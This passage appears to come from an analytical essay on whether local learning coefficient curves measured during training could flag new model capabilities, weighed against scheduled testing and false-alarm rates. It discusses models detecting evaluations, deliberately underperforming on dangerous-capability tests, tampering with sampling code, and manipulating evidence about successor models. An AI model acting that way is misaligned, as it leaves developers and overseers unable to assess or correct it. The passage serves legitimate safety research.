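Anthropic warns in its scaling policy that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes the company's worry that a model could deliberately do badly on a dangerous-capability test, perhaps to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

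The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The same account reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

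A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has done so, and researchers already use internal measurements to look for this. At Anthropic, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews transcripts from automated audits, and a judge model scores each for signs that the audited model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored high, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

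It isn't obvious whether tests make models look better or worse than they are. OpenAI studied models that often engage in "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore made these models look worse than they were. Models with better test scores also did better in real use, so a developer can still use such tests to compare models, even if the scores misstate how often each will misbehave.

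An LLC estimate made during pretraining should be harder for a model to game than a direct test. The sampler only scores predictions on a fixed body of text, so the model has no test scenario to recognise and no task to underperform on. If it deliberately predicted its training text badly, its loss would rise and the optimiser would push against that.

This protection is weaker in reinforcement learning, where the sampler relies on new attempts by the model, which might behave differently if it suspected a test. Another AI system could also tamper with the sampling if it writes or runs the code. Anthropic's policy considers the broader possibility that AI systems used inside AI companies could manipulate the evidence that staff use to assess their successors. And if developers abandon runs with alarming curves, they will select for runs whose curves look harmless, some of which may look that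 way even though something is wrong.

AISI's findings are a reason to want a signal that a model can't easily influence, but they concern monitors that read a model's actions and reasoning text. They are not evidence that an LLC curve is such a signal, and its resistance to a model's influence has not yet been shown.

### What an alarm leaves undone

If the alarm is real, the developer knows that something changed between two checkpoints but not what, as with the unexplained stages in Hoogland and colleagues' small language model. The developer would then have to run the usual tests. If nobody has written a test for the new ability, those tests may find nothing and leave the alarm unexplained. So the method loses part of its main advantage when someone has to act on it. A better response might be to have auditor agents look for differences between the two checkpoints, since the alarm would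 at least narrow down where in training they need to look.

OpenAI already uses an internal signal that identifies what it detects. Constantin reports that its activation classifiers, programs that read a network's internal activity, sample every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. OpenAI requires them for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one called Sol, and they add about 20 per cent to the compute. A whole-model LLC curve would add a smaller share under most published settings, so the compute needed for sampling shouldn't by itself deter such a company. Classifiers are limited because people have to choose what they should recognise.

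Gradual gains cause a different problem because the thresholds in developers' rules are levels of capability. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. A model that got slightly better at finding software vulnerabilities at every checkpoint could cross a critical threshold without a sudden change that would set off a milestone monitor.

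A rule that triggers at a set level can use a measure that rises or falls steadily, and OpenAI's leaders have proposed such a rule. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes their plan for common safety standards, which would require companies to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would be based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2 nats per token gives a perplexity of about 7.4. Measuring it takes almost no extra compute, and a perplexity limit would trigger a review however smoothly the model improved.

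OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The LLC would be no easier to compare, because the estimates depend on the sampler's settings. This difficulty matters less to a developer watching one run than to a regulator comparing laboratories.

Testing at fixed intervals is even simpler. A rule that requires tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute detects both gradual and sudden gains, though it may detect a sudden one late. An outsider can check whether the developer followed the rule without judging a smoothing window or a localization strength.

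### How many alarms would be real

Real milestones are rare among checkpoints, so even an accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a run has 1,000 checkpoints, five of which are real milestones, and the monitor detects 90 per cent of milestones and raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of the other checkpoints. It would raise about 50 false alarms (995 × 0.05) and four or five true ones (5 × 0.9), so roughly one alarm in twelve would be real.

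With $N$ checkpoints, $m$ milestones, a detection rate $D$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the expected share of alarms that are real is about

$$\frac{Dm}{Dm + f(N-m)}$$

Better detection hardly helps, because only one alarm in eleven would be real even if the monitor caught all five milestones. Cutting the false-alarm rate helps a great deal, as the table shows for the same five milestones and 90 per cent detection. The last column assumes that the developer has no monitor and spreads the same number of test sessions evenly over a 90-day run.

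| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Average wait for the next scheduled test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 4.5 | 8% | 0.8 days |
| 1% | 10 | 4.5 | 31% | 3.1 days |
| 0.5% | 5 | 4.5 | 47% | 4.7 days |
| 0.1% | 1 | 4.5 | 82% | 8.2 days |

At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the monitor triggers about 54 test sessions. A developer could instead hold 54 sessions at regular intervals, one every 1.7 days, and a new ability would go untested for 0.8 days on average. Checkpoints in this run are about two hours apart, so if the plateau rule needs five more checkpoints to confirm a plateau, the monitor's alarm comes about half a day late. The monitor would then save a few hours on average, which doesn't justify missing one milestone in ten.

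The developer could reduce false alarms by estimating the LLC again after each alarm. If every false alarm came from sampling noise, an independent repeat would remove all but two or three, and about six in ten of the remaining alarms would be real. But changes in the learning rate or the data mixture also bend the curve, and a repeat would confirm the bend. If half of the 50 false alarms came from such changes, about 26 would remain after the repeat, alongside four true alarms.

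Smoothing also helps because neighbouring points on a smoothed curve share most of their data, so false alarms will tend to come in runs. If each run of five is investigated together, the 50 false alarms need only about ten investigations.

### The accuracy and lead time worth acting on

The accuracy the monitor needs depends on how the developer responds to an alarm. If an alarm only brings forward a round of tests, a false-alarm rate of about 0.5 per cent per checkpoint would make the monitor clearly useful. About half the alarms would be real, and the monitor would detect milestones around four days earlier on average than a fixed schedule of tests. The developer would still want some scheduled tests to catch gradual gains and the milestones the monitor misses.

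Pausing training would delay the run much more. If each alarm stopped the run for three days of tests, the 54 alarms at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would add more than 160 days to a 90-day run. A 0.1 per cent rate would add about 16 days, similar to OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August.

These figures assume that the behaviour changes at the same time as the signal. An earlier signal would be more useful, but it would need to lead the behaviour by at least three and a half days, or about 40 checkpoints, to allow half a day to confirm the flat spot and three days to examine the model. Developers could use that time to tighten the sandbox, write new tests or look inside the network.

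An early alarm is also harder to check. If the new ability doesn't affect behaviour yet, no test will detect it, and the results will look the same as after a false alarm. Staff who have investigated dozens of false alarms would have good reason to ignore the alarm. So the earlier the alarm, the more the developer has to trust the signal, and the lower its false-alarm rate needs to be.

Hoogland, Carroll, Ji and their colleagues measured how closely internal estimates track changes in a network, but they did not build an alarm from those estimates or measure its detection rate, false-alarm rate and lead time. Existing results give only hints about how such an alarm would perform. The LLC spikes were missing in some of Carroll and colleagues' runs, which suggests that 90 per cent detection may be optimistic. The nearest evidence on false alarms is the temporary peaks that Arnold and colleagues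 found in Pythia's output, though these come from a different measure. Xu found an early sign of induction heads, but with only ten checkpoints per model, its lead over the behaviour could have been anything from zero to a large part of the run.
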